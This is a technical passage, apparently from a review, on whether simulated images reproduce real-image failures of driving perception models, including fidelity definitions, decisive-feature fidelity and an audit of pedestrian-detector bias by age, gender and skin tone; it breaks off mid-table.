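partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between real and synthetic scores, a is the correlation of size with the real score, and b is its correlation with the synthetic score. If r, a and b are all 0.7, controlling for size reduces the correlation between real and synthetic scores to 0.41. If a and b are both 0.84, it falls to about zero. Rosenzweig and colleagues do not report a or b. A simple check would be to pair each real image with the painted version of a different street whose pedestrians are about as large. If the correlation stayed near 0.7, little of it would be due to the particular scene.

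When a developer wants to know whether the model overlooks small people, size is not a nuisance variable, and the synthetic images ought to reproduce its effect. But the 0.7 is not evidence about clothing or skin, because the masks only mark a region as "person" and the generator adds both.

Suppose the model misses 12% of real people in dark coats and 8% of those in light coats, and both kinds of coat are equally common. The generator assigns coat colors independently of the original photographs, so whichever color people wore in the photographs, half of them have dark coats in the synthetic images and half have light ones. If synthetic people are otherwise as easy to detect as real ones, the model misses 10% of both groups in the synthetic images. A tester who sorted the pairs by the coat in the photograph would wrongly conclude that the weakness disappears in synthetic images, because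 each group now contains both dark and light coats.

Synthetic images preserve age a little better because the outline keeps a child's height and build, though the generator may add an adult's face or clothes. They preserve lighting less well because Cityscapes has only daytime images, so a generator trained on them had no examples of dusk to learn from.

The generator and the tested network were both trained on Cityscapes, which probably raises the correlation between results on real and synthetic images. The correlation could be lower in another city or with another camera. In the larger set of 15,000 frames, the masks came from another neural network instead of from people. If that network missed a pedestrian, the generator did not draw one, and the tested network's failure to detect that pedestrian in the real frame was not counted either. These pedestrians are likely to be among the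 hardest for the tested network too, especially since it shares a basic design with the network that made the masks.

### Comparing the mistakes themselves

Two images can have the same IoU for different reasons. Imagine that the network labels 70% of a child's pixels correctly in both, but takes the rest for pavement in the real image and for a parked car in the synthetic one. To catch such differences, Rosenzweig and colleagues compared the distribution of errors:

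1. For one class, such as person, take all the pixels in an image that truly belong to it.
2. Calculate the share that the network assigned to each of the 19 classes. The shares add up to 1.
3. Average the shares over all real images, and separately over all synthetic images.
4. Compare the two lists, then repeat for the next class.

The lists differed, and the researchers conclude that errors do not always transfer. On the 15,000 frames, the lists were fairly similar for classes that cover large areas, such as road, pavement, building and sky. For example, the network mostly mistook pavement for road or building. Agreement on large surfaces is of limited use to someone testing pedestrian detection. The averages in step 3 could also match even if the network made its mistakes on different images, or in different parts of them.

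The researchers therefore trained a *discriminator*, a program that predicts from the network's output whether the input was real or synthetic. It used 35 measurements of each region the network had marked, including the region's size and how uncertain the network was inside the region and along its edge. The discriminator was mostly successful, and did even better when it was given only regions that were complete errors, which are the ones testers care about. On the 500 pairs, its rules mostly concerned the edges of regions, probably because vid2vid has trouble producing clean boundaries.

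This test is demanding, perhaps too much so. A network could make the same decisions on both images but be slightly less certain at the edges of painted people, and the discriminator would be able to tell the outputs apart. Rosenzweig and colleagues say that testers may not need to close the gap fully. However, the discriminator's accuracy did not follow the differences in IoU between real and painted images, so a class could score similarly on both and still have outputs that were easy to tell apart.

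The researchers also tried the second stage, using vid2vid to paint images from the masks of 100 random CARLA videos. The network's mean IoU fell to 0.196, about 0.07 below its score on the painted Cityscapes images, and it varied from video to video. Some videos may contain situations that the network can't handle. Others may contain things that vid2vid can't paint, such as the patch in one image that looks almost like a stop sign. The videos have no real counterparts, so the scores aren't enough to distinguish these two causes. The researchers left the search for the network's weak spots to later work.

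### Four kinds of fidelity

No synthetic image matches a real one in every respect, so a tester has to decide which differences matter. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024), Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao distinguish four kinds of fidelity. In the table, x is a synthetic image made from a scene description, x′ is a real image that fits the same description, and f is the model. Each ε is a tolerance that the tester sets.

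| Kind of fidelity | What has to match | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the pixels | distance between x and x′ ≤ ε |
| Latent-feature | the network's internal values at chosen layers | distance at every chosen layer ≤ ε |
| Output | the model's detections or labels | distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ ε |
| Safety-aware | the part of the output that matters for safety | identical |

Cheng and colleagues prove a lemma that gives a condition for a model to produce similar outputs on a realistic synthetic image x and a matching real image. A model is *locally robust* around x with radius R if its output changes by no more than the output tolerance whenever the input changes by no more than R. If the model is locally robust in this sense and some matching real image lies within R of x, the outputs for the two images differ by no more than the tolerance. This follows because the real image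 is one of the inputs that the robustness condition covers.

The lemma is more useful as a warning than as a method because R may be tiny. Neural networks can change their output after alterations too small for a person to see, and a rendered street will differ from a photograph by far more. Beyond R the lemma gives no guarantee, though the outputs may still match. Closeness in raw pixels also may not be the best goal. Lindström and colleagues compared four measures of image quality with BEVFormer's detection agreement and found that all four were related to it, most strongly the two that compare images using a neural network's features.

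Cheng and colleagues illustrate safety-aware fidelity with an emergency braking system in the rain. One car is close ahead and another is far away, and only the near one matters for braking. The table lists some possible results.

| Cars found in the real image | Cars found in the synthetic image | Same output? | Safety-aware match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | near car only | no | no |
| both | near car only | no | yes |
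| neither | far car only | no | yes |

In the top row, the model misses the near car in the real image but finds it in the synthetic one, so the simulated test hides a dangerous failure. In the middle row, the images differ only in the far car, which the definition ignores, so they count as a match. The bottom row is also a match, because the model misses the near car in both images. Safety-aware fidelity measures whether the simulator reproduces the danger, so a model can fail badly on a simulator with high safety-aware fidelity.

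In their experiment, Cheng and colleagues used the size of an object's bounding box to decide whether it was too far away to matter, and ignored small objects. They acknowledge that this is an oversimplification. Applied to pedestrians, a cut-off that includes adults up to 40 metres away would include a child of half the height only up to 20 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and firm braking. A child 25 metres ahead would therefore be ignored even though the car could not stop in time.

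The definitions also have a loophole, because they require only that *some* real image fitting the description gives a matching result. Suppose the model misses 12% of real children at dusk. The real images then include both detections and misses, so any simulated child has a match whether or not the model detects it. A simulator would pass even if the model missed every child in it, or none. Cheng and colleagues call their definition one-sided because it requires real images to reproduce synthetic results but not the reverse. In practice they compared each synthetic image with one particular photograph, which is much stricter. But a tester who relied on the definition alone would learn nothing about miss rates, and therefore nothing about how the model performs on subgroups.

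### Tuning the synthetic images

If a simulator's images don't match well enough, a developer can adjust them without changing the model. Cheng and colleagues tried this with 90 street photographs from KITTI and three general-purpose detectors. They made three synthetic versions of each photograph. One had the look of CARLA. A generator produced the other two, following the photograph's outlines for one and its estimated depth for the other.

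The CARLA-style set consists of photographs restyled to look like CARLA images, not scenes from CARLA itself, so every car keeps its real shape and place. The researchers did this to keep the content of each pair the same, but it means the results can't show how well CARLA's own streets and vehicles stand in for real ones.

Each sufficiently large object that a detector found in one image of a pair but missed in the other counted as an inconsistency. One photograph shows six nearby cars, of which the detector found four. In the synthetic version, it found the other two but missed one of the original four. That makes three inconsistencies, although the number of detected cars rose only from four to five.

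The researchers tuned the images by varying contrast, brightness and sharpness, each from 0.8 to 1.2 times its original value in steps of 0.1, which gives 125 combinations. The table shows the number of inconsistencies at the best and worst settings.

| Detector | CARLA style | From outlines | From depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 / 123 | 216 / 231 | 230 / 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 / 244 | 475 / 512 | 592 / 610 |
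| SSD300 | 105 / 130 | 107 / 117 | 240 / 256 |

The best setting has between 3% and 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst. These figures overstate the benefit of tuning, because the fair comparison is with the untouched images, whose count must lie between those of the best and worst settings. The researchers also used the same 90 images to choose the best setting and to score it. With 125 settings to choose from, some would score better by luck. The researchers acknowledge this problem and planned to use separate images for tuning and testing in later work.

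The choice of generator made a bigger difference than the tuning, and its effect depended on the detector. For FCOS, the images made from outlines produced about twice as many inconsistencies as the CARLA-style images, while for SSD300 the numbers were nearly equal. The best settings also differed between detectors. On the CARLA-style images, FCOS agreed best with its real-image results at the highest contrast, and SSD300 did so at the lowest. All nine of the best settings had at least one value at the edge of the permitted range, so a wider search might have found better ones.

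Cheng and colleagues also had ChatGPT describe each photograph and the image generator DALL-E 3 create a new image from the description. They could not reliably control how many cars appeared or where, so they could not check whether the detector had found the same car in both images. Instead of comparing matched pairs, they compared miss rates for nearby objects.

Later attempts at tuning have had mixed results. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) used 2,126 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. It reported that tuning made the synthetic images look more like the real ones and made the evidence behind a model's outputs more similar within pairs, without reducing agreement between the outputs. In November 2026, Safaei and colleagues retrained entire generators under a stricter protocol and found no significant improvement in how closely that evidence matched.

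Their results show that tuning a generator for output agreement alone can make its images worse. The generators produced images in the style of Virtual KITTI, and the researchers ran three fixed models on 96 of these images and the corresponding KITTI photographs. The areas that one model marked as drivable in the real and synthetic images had an average IoU of 0.38 with an untuned generator and 0.44 with one tuned for this agreement. Tuning for steering agreement instead lowered the steering model's score from 0.36 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical angles, and visibly degraded the images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, pixels differed by an average of 0.28 from the image the generator was meant to reproduce, compared with 0.09 before tuning.

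Yet agreement about the drivable area rose to 0.51 on those broken images, higher than with the generator tuned for it. A developer who looked only at that score would have picked the worse images. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly warn in their survey that reducing one discrepancy does not show that simulated and physical tests lead to the same conclusion.

### Newer pairs, and one test by attribute

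Makers of driving simulators now use paired tests to show how good their images are. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents a world model for driving, runs a fixed detector on generated videos and the matching real ones and compares the detections. The researchers treat the scores as diagnostic proxies and say they can't replace tests in which the driving software reacts to the generated scene.

*SaLF* (2025) extends the comparison to planning. It runs a complete driving system on real and simulated versions of 187 highway sequences, then compares the system's detections, its predictions of other vehicles' movements and the end point of its planned path five seconds ahead. Comparing planned paths is an attractive way to decide which differences matter, because it uses what the car would do instead of a cut-off for small boxes. If the system misses a distant car in the simulation but plans the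 same path, the difference is harmless, at least for those five seconds.

A rendered image normally has a real counterpart only where a camera has been. Lindström and colleagues further trained BEVFormer on images with imitated reconstruction flaws, then compared its detections on rendered images with those on the original real images. Agreement fell from 77 to 60 when they moved the virtual camera two metres sideways. They had no real images from the new position, so they could not tell how much of the fall was due to worse image quality and how much to a harder view. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) solves this by reconstructing each street from the car's front camera alone and rendering the view of its front-left camera, which had recorded a real image for comparison.

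Scores like these pool large numbers of detections, so they could hide a large offset for one small group. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) breaks down results by attribute for a BMW prototype that answers questions about the cabin, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Unlike the studies of street images, it started with rendered scenes, 53 of which the team then restaged in a real car with three volunteers, real luggage and a baby doll. Three people who had not helped to develop the method judged that all 53 photographs showed the same scenes as the renderings.

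The prototype's answers on the rendered and real images agreed in 89% of comparisons. Disagreement was only about 2% for the driver's gender, the driver's emotion and the presence of a phone, but much higher for luggage on the back seat and for belted drivers in black shirts. The front seats partly hid the luggage, and the researchers suspect that a black belt on a black shirt is easy to overlook in the rendering. A tester would therefore need the results for each attribute, not just the average, to know where the simulator is reliable.

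That average is also less impressive than it sounds, because a system that answered 94% of questions correctly on each set, with unrelated errors, would give matching answers on the two sets 89% of the time by chance. The prototype also has some randomness. When given the same input repeatedly, it answered consistently in over 90% of cases. To allow for this, Sorokin and colleagues showed it each image in the paired test three times and took the majority answer.

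Restaging solves the problem of the missing coats because the tester picks the shirt in both images, but it is slow. The 53 scenes took up to six hours in a parked car, and a street at dusk with children in it would be far harder to arrange. Image generators would be quicker, but the researchers found that current ones, including NanoBanana and GPT-Image-1, still changed the scene while making it look more realistic. Sometimes they moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side. Azer and Flohr saw pedestrians turned around in translated CARLA videos, which causes the same problem for road scenes because the model's two results are then for different poses.

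## Checking whether the model relies on the same evidence in both images

A model's outputs may match in a paired test even when the model relies on different parts of the two images. In an example from *Quantifying Fidelity*, a driving model steers 20 degrees left in both images, but it responds to a pedestrian in the real image and a road sign in the synthetic one. Output fidelity and safety-aware fidelity, as Cheng and colleagues define them, are both perfect in this example.

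The difference causes no visible error in the original pair, but it matters when the developer builds a new scene with no real counterpart. If they remove the sign and keep the pedestrian, the simulated car drives straight on, although a real car would still steer away. If they keep the sign and hide the pedestrian behind a van, the simulated car still steers away, so the test may hide a failure that would occur on a real road.

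*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models with the same score on held-out data often behave very differently in use, because the score doesn't determine which cues a model learns. A simulated test involves only one model, but its agreement on 100 matched pairs similarly doesn't determine how the model uses the images.

### From an edited image to a map of evidence

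*A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (Park, Pahk and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare more than outputs. It compared a lane-detection network's attention maps, which show where its internal signals are strongest, for real images of a Korean test road and for CARLA images. In the last layer examined, similarity to the real maps was 0.88 for plain CARLA images and 0.97 for restyled ones. But the similarity scores came from histograms of the maps, which count bright pixels without recording where they are, so a network that responded to lane markings in one set and to clouds in the other could still score close to 1.

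Safaei and colleagues compare locations. Their measure, decisive-feature fidelity (DFF), uses the smallest edit to an image that shifts the model's output by a set amount:

1. Reduce the output to one number, s(x). For a steering model this is the predicted steering value. For a model that marks drivable road or lane lines, it is the average probability over all pixels.
2. Set a target 0.1 above or below the model's own prediction.
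3. Starting from the image x, adjust the pixels step by step to find an edited image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible: (s(x′) − target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′). The first term pulls the output towards the target and the second keeps the edit small. TV, or total variation, measures differences between neighbouring pixels, so the third term discourages speckle.
4. Of all the edited images that achieved at least 80% of the shift, keep the one with the smallest change.
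5. Average the absolute change at each pixel over the three colour channels. The result is the decisive map M(x).

The researchers do this separately for the real and the synthetic image, average each map over a 16 × 16 grid, and calculate

DFF = (1/256) Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

where the sum runs over the 256 cells. Despite the word "fidelity", a lower value means a closer match.

On a grid of only four cells, if the edit changes the first cell by 0.04 in the real image and the third cell by 0.04 in the synthetic one, the distance is (0.04² + 0.04²)/4 = 0.0008. If it changes the first cell in both images, but by 0.04 in one and 0.08 in the other, the distance is (0.08 − 0.04)²/4 = 0.0004, even though the evidence is in the same place. DFF therefore depends on both the location of the evidence and the size of the change. In the researchers' breakdown, size contributed more for the drivable-area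 model and location contributed more for the other two.

The smallest edit also may not fall on anything meaningful. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that such an edit is an adversarial perturbation, a near-invisible change that can fool a network. The smallest edit that stops a classifier from recognising a bird, for example, often spreads over the whole image rather than staying on the bird, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. The researchers' edits fell on objects more reliably once they added a penalty for disturbing the network's middle layers. The formula for DFF has no such penalty.

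### Summing the evidence by road, sky and building

A heat map gives a developer little idea of what to repair. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, therefore group the evidence into 19 concepts, such as road, sky, building and person. A separate segmentation network, Mask2Former, supplies a label for each grid cell. The importance of a concept, c, is the average edit in its cells, or 0 if it has none. The concept-level distance is

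C-DFF = (1/19) Σ (c_real − c_synthetic)²

summed over the concepts. The individual differences show which concepts gain or lose weight in the synthetic image.

The researchers found that terrain, walls and sky mattered more to the steering model in Virtual KITTI 2's renderings than in the matching KITTI photographs, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings mattered less. In their later benchmark, poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation mattered less in the images made by generators. The importance of terrain changed in opposite directions in the two studies, so neither list is a general guide to what simulators get wrong.

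Mask2Former's labels add some uncertainty. Replacing them with the simulator's labels on the synthetic images changed the lane-line model's average distance by about a tenth. The researchers couldn't repeat this check on the photographs, which have no simulator labels.

The grid is also too coarse for pedestrians. In a KITTI image of 1,248 × 376 pixels, each cell is about 78 pixels wide and 24 high and takes its label from a single pixel. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high would have no cell labelled as pedestrian about three times out of four, and the edit at that spot would count towards the road or building behind them. Safaei and colleagues advise caution with small classes.

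### The November 2026 benchmark

The benchmark pairs each of 96 KITTI photographs, taken from three drives, with a counterpart from each of ten image generators. With three fixed models, for steering, drivable area and lane lines, this gives 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons.

Safaei and colleagues looked for cases that ordinary checks would pass even though the evidence the model used had changed. They ranked the comparisons by how faithful they appeared, combining output agreement with similarity to the image the generator was meant to reproduce. They also ranked them by evidence mismatch, using the worse of the DFF and C-DFF ranks. In 426 cases (14.8%), the synthetic image looked faithful but the evidence was badly mismatched. Two unrelated rankings would produce about 389 such cases (13.5%). The count alone is therefore not alarming, but it would be far lower if faithful-looking images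 usually preserved the evidence.

"Faithful" here is relative to the rest of the benchmark. Average output agreement was only 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, where 1 means identical outputs. A steering score of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of about 0.23 in the steering value, more than twice the shift used to find the decisive evidence. The lane-line example that the researchers chose as an illustration has an agreement of 0.20, so its outputs differ less than usual, but it does not show the model producing the same output for a different reason.

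Correlations don't require a cut-off. If matching outputs came with matching evidence, the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF would be strongly negative. The table shows the results for the main benchmark and for 60 pairs from two other drives, which the researchers had kept out of the generators' training. It also shows the results when they replaced the edited images with a simpler method, a gradient map of how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

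| Model | Main benchmark | Held-out drives | Held-out drives, gradient maps | Rank correlation between the two methods' distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.29 | 0.11 |

Most of these correlations were close to zero, and they changed little when the researchers removed the effect of edit size from DFF. Similarity in the models' internal features did not predict DFF well either.

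A correlation near zero can mean that outputs and evidence are unrelated, or that the measure of evidence is too noisy to reveal a relationship. Noise is a serious possibility for steering and lane lines, where the two methods agree poorly (last column). If both methods were noisy measures of the same thing, even a perfect correlation of −1 would appear as only about −√0.13 = −0.36 for steering and −√0.11 = −0.33 for lane lines. The drivable-area result is more convincing because the correlation is still weak even though the two methods largely agree.

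### Which map is the evidence?

Explanation methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six of them. For an image classifier, the maps from two gradient-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.001, while those from two methods that hide whole patches of the image had one of about 0.90. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods calculate the same quantity. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the image, while an edited image shows the effect of a larger one, so their maps could differ without either being wrong, and a tester would still have to decide which to use.

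*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that explanations from a single method can also change with its parameters. Safaei and colleagues checked one source of variation by restarting the search for the smallest edit from slightly different images. The maps stayed similar, with average rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, but they tested only six photographs.

A stable attribution map can still mark pixels that the network doesn't rely on. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, tested maps for segmentation networks by covering the fifth of an object's pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. The method that did best on this test was the least stable when they slightly altered the image. The same test would be a useful check on maps that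 a conclusion depends on.

### A planted cue

Safaei and colleagues made two altered copies of the steering model to test whether DFF responds when a model uses different evidence. They added a small patch to the top left of each training image. For one copy, the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering value and the road did not, so the model learned to follow the patch. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so the model had to keep using the road.

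On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch to match the original model's prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, scoring 0.66 out of 1, so output agreement could not distinguish them. Their DFF distances from the original did differ, at 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the copy that followed the patch and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the copy that used the road.

This is the best evidence that the method works, but it also shows how blurred the maps are. The patch covered 4.9% of the image and received about 17% of the edit, 3.5 times its share. The other 83% fell elsewhere, even though this copy almost ignored the road. The distance between the original and the copy that also used the road was about the same as the average distance between a photograph and its synthetic image from the basic generator (2.4 × 10⁻⁴). The two set-ups differ, but a distance of that size does not prove that a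 model has switched to other evidence.

The researchers could not build a similar control for the drivable-area and lane-line models. They tried planting a misleading cue in the synthetic images themselves, which is closer to what a flawed simulator would do, but this produced no significant response. They attribute that result to their simplified method of planting the cue. They also replaced the steering model's learned weights with random ones. Its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals, so the maps partly reflect the image rather than anything the model has learned.

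In the successful control, the researchers also knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the tester doesn't know the cue, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, and asked 200 people to judge such models using explanations. None of the explanation methods was effective for people who didn't already know the cue. Some maps also highlighted a false cue in models that did not use it.

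Comparing two maps helps here because a tester can notice a mismatch without knowing its cause. But the explanations did worst on blur, and many rendering flaws are more like blur than a patch in the corner.

### Training generators to match the evidence

If DFF measures something a simulator gets wrong, training a generator to reduce it should help. The successful tuning reported in *Quantifying Fidelity* used a small network to choose settings for an existing generator, such as its random seed, contrast and blur. The average distance on held-out pairs fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. These values are not comparable with those above because they come from a different way of making the maps. The improvements for drivable area and lane lines look small, since a tenth of the pairs used for calibration had distances above 0.57 and 0.58 respectively.

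Safaei and colleagues later retrained ten generators. The basic one learned only to reproduce its target images. Of the other nine, three were also trained for output agreement, three for a lower DFF, and three for concept-level agreement. The retraining produced no significant gain. The largest average gain over the basic generator was about a tenth of a standard deviation, but with only 96 pairs the confidence intervals were wide, so a small benefit remains possible.

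The researchers can't say why the earlier gain disappeared, because they had changed the type of tuning, the test protocol and how they made the maps. To save computing time, they also trained with a shorter search for the edited image and a larger target shift than they used in the final evaluation, so the generators were not learning to reduce quite the same quantity that the benchmark measured. Running the original tuning method on the new benchmark would narrow down the explanations.

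### Applying the method to pedestrians

None of the three models detects pedestrians, and the benchmark has no results by age, clothing or light. All of its images come from five drives in and around one German city. For the child behind the van, a tester could find the smallest edit that lowers the detector's confidence in the child's box by 0.1. That edit might fall on the child's legs in the photograph and on the edge of the van in the rendering. A complete miss would be harder to study, because there may be no box to start from. Comparisons between children and adults would also have to allow for size, since a small figure may need a different amount of editing even if the model uses the same evidence.

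Safaei and colleagues propose DFF as a screening tool. A large distance is a reason to review or reject a simulated result, but a small one does not show that the result is safe to use. Screening takes about one second per image and model. The cut-offs are percentiles of distances in the benchmark, so a flagged pair is unusual but not necessarily dangerous.

When a developer has altered a scene, there is no real image to match it, so *Quantifying Fidelity* recommends checking whether the evidence the model relies on stays stable as the simulated scene changes. This check can't reveal a false cue present in every version of the scene.

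No experiment has yet linked a large DFF to failures on real roads. Researchers could test this directly by taking pairs on which the model's outputs match, sorting them by DFF, and making the same change to each real scene and its simulated copy, such as parking a van in front of the pedestrian. If DFF helps predict transfer, the outputs should diverge more often in the pairs that started with a large DFF.

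## Checking simulated findings against labelled real images

Without matching pairs of simulated and real images, a developer can still check whether a model that does badly on a subgroup in simulation also does badly on it in real images. The real images can show different scenes, but the people in them need attribute labels. Human annotators can add these labels, or another model can add them faster but with more mistakes.

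### An audit of eight detectors

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight public detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100k, which was recorded in the United States. Two people independently judged each pedestrian's gender and whether they were a child or an adult, and a third helped settle disagreements. This produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, but only 591 of the pedestrians were children. For skin tone, the researchers used 3,513 existing labels from BDD100k, because the European images showed too few dark-skinned people.

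The table gives the percentage of each group that each detector missed. The first four are general object detectors and the other four are designed for pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
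| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 20.1 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it doesn't come from one unusual set of images. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that the detectors of its time were clearly worse at detecting children.

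The cause is less clear. Li and colleagues suspect size, because children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults whose boxes were equally tall, which would have tested this. The annotators judged age from physical appearance and may have labelled some short adults as children, which would weaken even that comparison. Two annotators can make the same mistake, so their high agreement doesn't rule this out.

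The real gap may be larger than 20 points. The annotators labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, because age and gender are hard to judge otherwise. Any such height limit excludes children at distances where adults are still tall enough to be labelled.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the large surplus of adults had distorted the result. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. This is expected, because a random sample of adults has about the same miss rate as all of them. The check can't show whether the 591 children are typical.

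The average gap was 1.2 points for gender, which was not significant, and 0.4 points for skin tone. An early version of the audit was nevertheless titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. Despite the small average gap for skin tone, three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, while none of the pedestrian detectors showed a significant difference.

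### What changes at night

All groups fared worse at night. The table shows miss rates averaged over the eight detectors, in per cent.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Light skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the detectors' biases. The evidence is clear for gender, where the gap grew from 0.1 points by day to 3.4 points at night, and six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often. For age, the result depends on the measure. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, but the ratio of children's miss rate to adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7.

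The night result for children is also based on a small sample, as the published percentages imply that the night images contain only 71 children. YOLOX missed 39 of them, or 55% (95% confidence interval about 43% to 66%).

The overall age gap in miss rates, 20.1 points, is smaller than the gap in either day or night images alone, because about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appear in night images. The night images therefore raise the adults' overall miss rate more, which narrows the gap. A simulator with the wrong mix of scenes distorts findings in the same way, so the mix needs the same care in real test images.

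A bias can seem to vanish when a subgroup is small. In rain, three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. But judging from the percentages, the rainy images included only 20 children. PRNet's gap grew slightly in rain, from 20.4 to 21.7 points, and lost significance because there were too few children to measure it well.

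The researchers propose brightening images before passing them to the detector. They did not test this, and their data can't show that it would help, because day and night images differ in more than brightness.

### Labelling real images with CLIP

Labelling 20,000 pedestrians by hand is a lot of work, and a developer may also want labels for clothing colour and other attributes. In their 2025 study of systematic weaknesses, Gannamaneni and colleagues automated the labelling with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to score how well an image matches a phrase. The software cuts each pedestrian out of the street image, and CLIP, without any training for this task, picks the description that fits best, such as "young" or "adult".

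CLIP had done well on celebrity portraits in earlier tests, but it did worse on pedestrians in Cityscapes, who may be in unusual poses, in poor light or half hidden. The researchers removed the smallest pedestrians before labelling because even a person can't judge age from a few blurred pixels. They also wanted to stop size from dominating the list of weaknesses, and they considered distant people less relevant to safety. However, the filter can remove a child but keep an adult at the same distance, as can the 50-pixel limit in the audit.

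The researchers checked 60 crops by hand for each label to measure how often CLIP was right. The table shows CLIP's precision on BDD100k, Cityscapes and the railway dataset RailSem19. Precision here is the share of crops with a given label that really have the attribute.

| CLIP's label | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Young | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
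| Female | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Male | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| White skin | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Dark skin | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

CLIP found nearly all the young people in each dataset, but it also labelled many adults "young". In the railway images, more than half of the people with that label were adults.

Some attributes don't need CLIP. The bounding box gives a pedestrian's size, and BDD100k already records occlusion. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes a two-stage method that distinguishes people hidden by objects, by other pedestrians, or by both.

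### Correcting for wrong labels

Wrong labels mix the groups and so blur the difference between them. If a developer knows how often the labels are right, they can reverse the mixing. Let c and a be the true miss rates for children and adults. Let e₁ be the miss rate among people labelled "child" and e₂ the rate among people labelled "adult", and let p₁ and p₂ be the precision of the two labels. Then

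e₁ = p₁c + (1 − p₁)a

e₂ = (1 − p₂)c + p₂a

Solving for the true rates gives

c = [p₂e₁ − (1 − p₁)e₂] / (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

a = [p₁e₂ − (1 − p₂)e₁] / (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

For example, a model might miss 20% of the people labelled "child" and 10% of those labelled "adult", where the "child" labels have a precision of 0.8 and the "adult" labels 0.9. The true miss rate is then (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.10)/0.7 = 22.9% for children and (0.8 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.20)/0.7 = 8.6% for adults. Label errors reduced the measured gap from 14.3 percentage points to 10.

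The observed gap, e₁ − e₂, equals the true gap times (p₁ + p₂ − 1). With the precisions for "young" and "adult" in the railway images, this factor is 0.42 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.39, so any observed age gap would be less than half the true one. When the factor is close to zero, the labels hardly separate the groups, and the correction magnifies small fluctuations. The researchers' software discards such results.

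The precision is itself an estimate. If 60 checked crops give a precision of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.88. In the example, the corrected miss rate for children would then be about 25% at the lower precision and 22% at the higher, before allowing for uncertainty in the observed miss rates.

### When both models find the same people hard

The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are independent of the tested model's mistakes within each age group. The model must miss the same share of children whether CLIP labelled them "child" or "adult", and likewise for adults. Darkness, blur and occlusion can break this assumption because they make a person harder to both label and detect.

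In the next table, the observed miss rates and label precisions are the same as in the example, but the model misses many more of the people whom CLIP mislabelled.

| CLIP's label | True group | People | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 800 | 120 |
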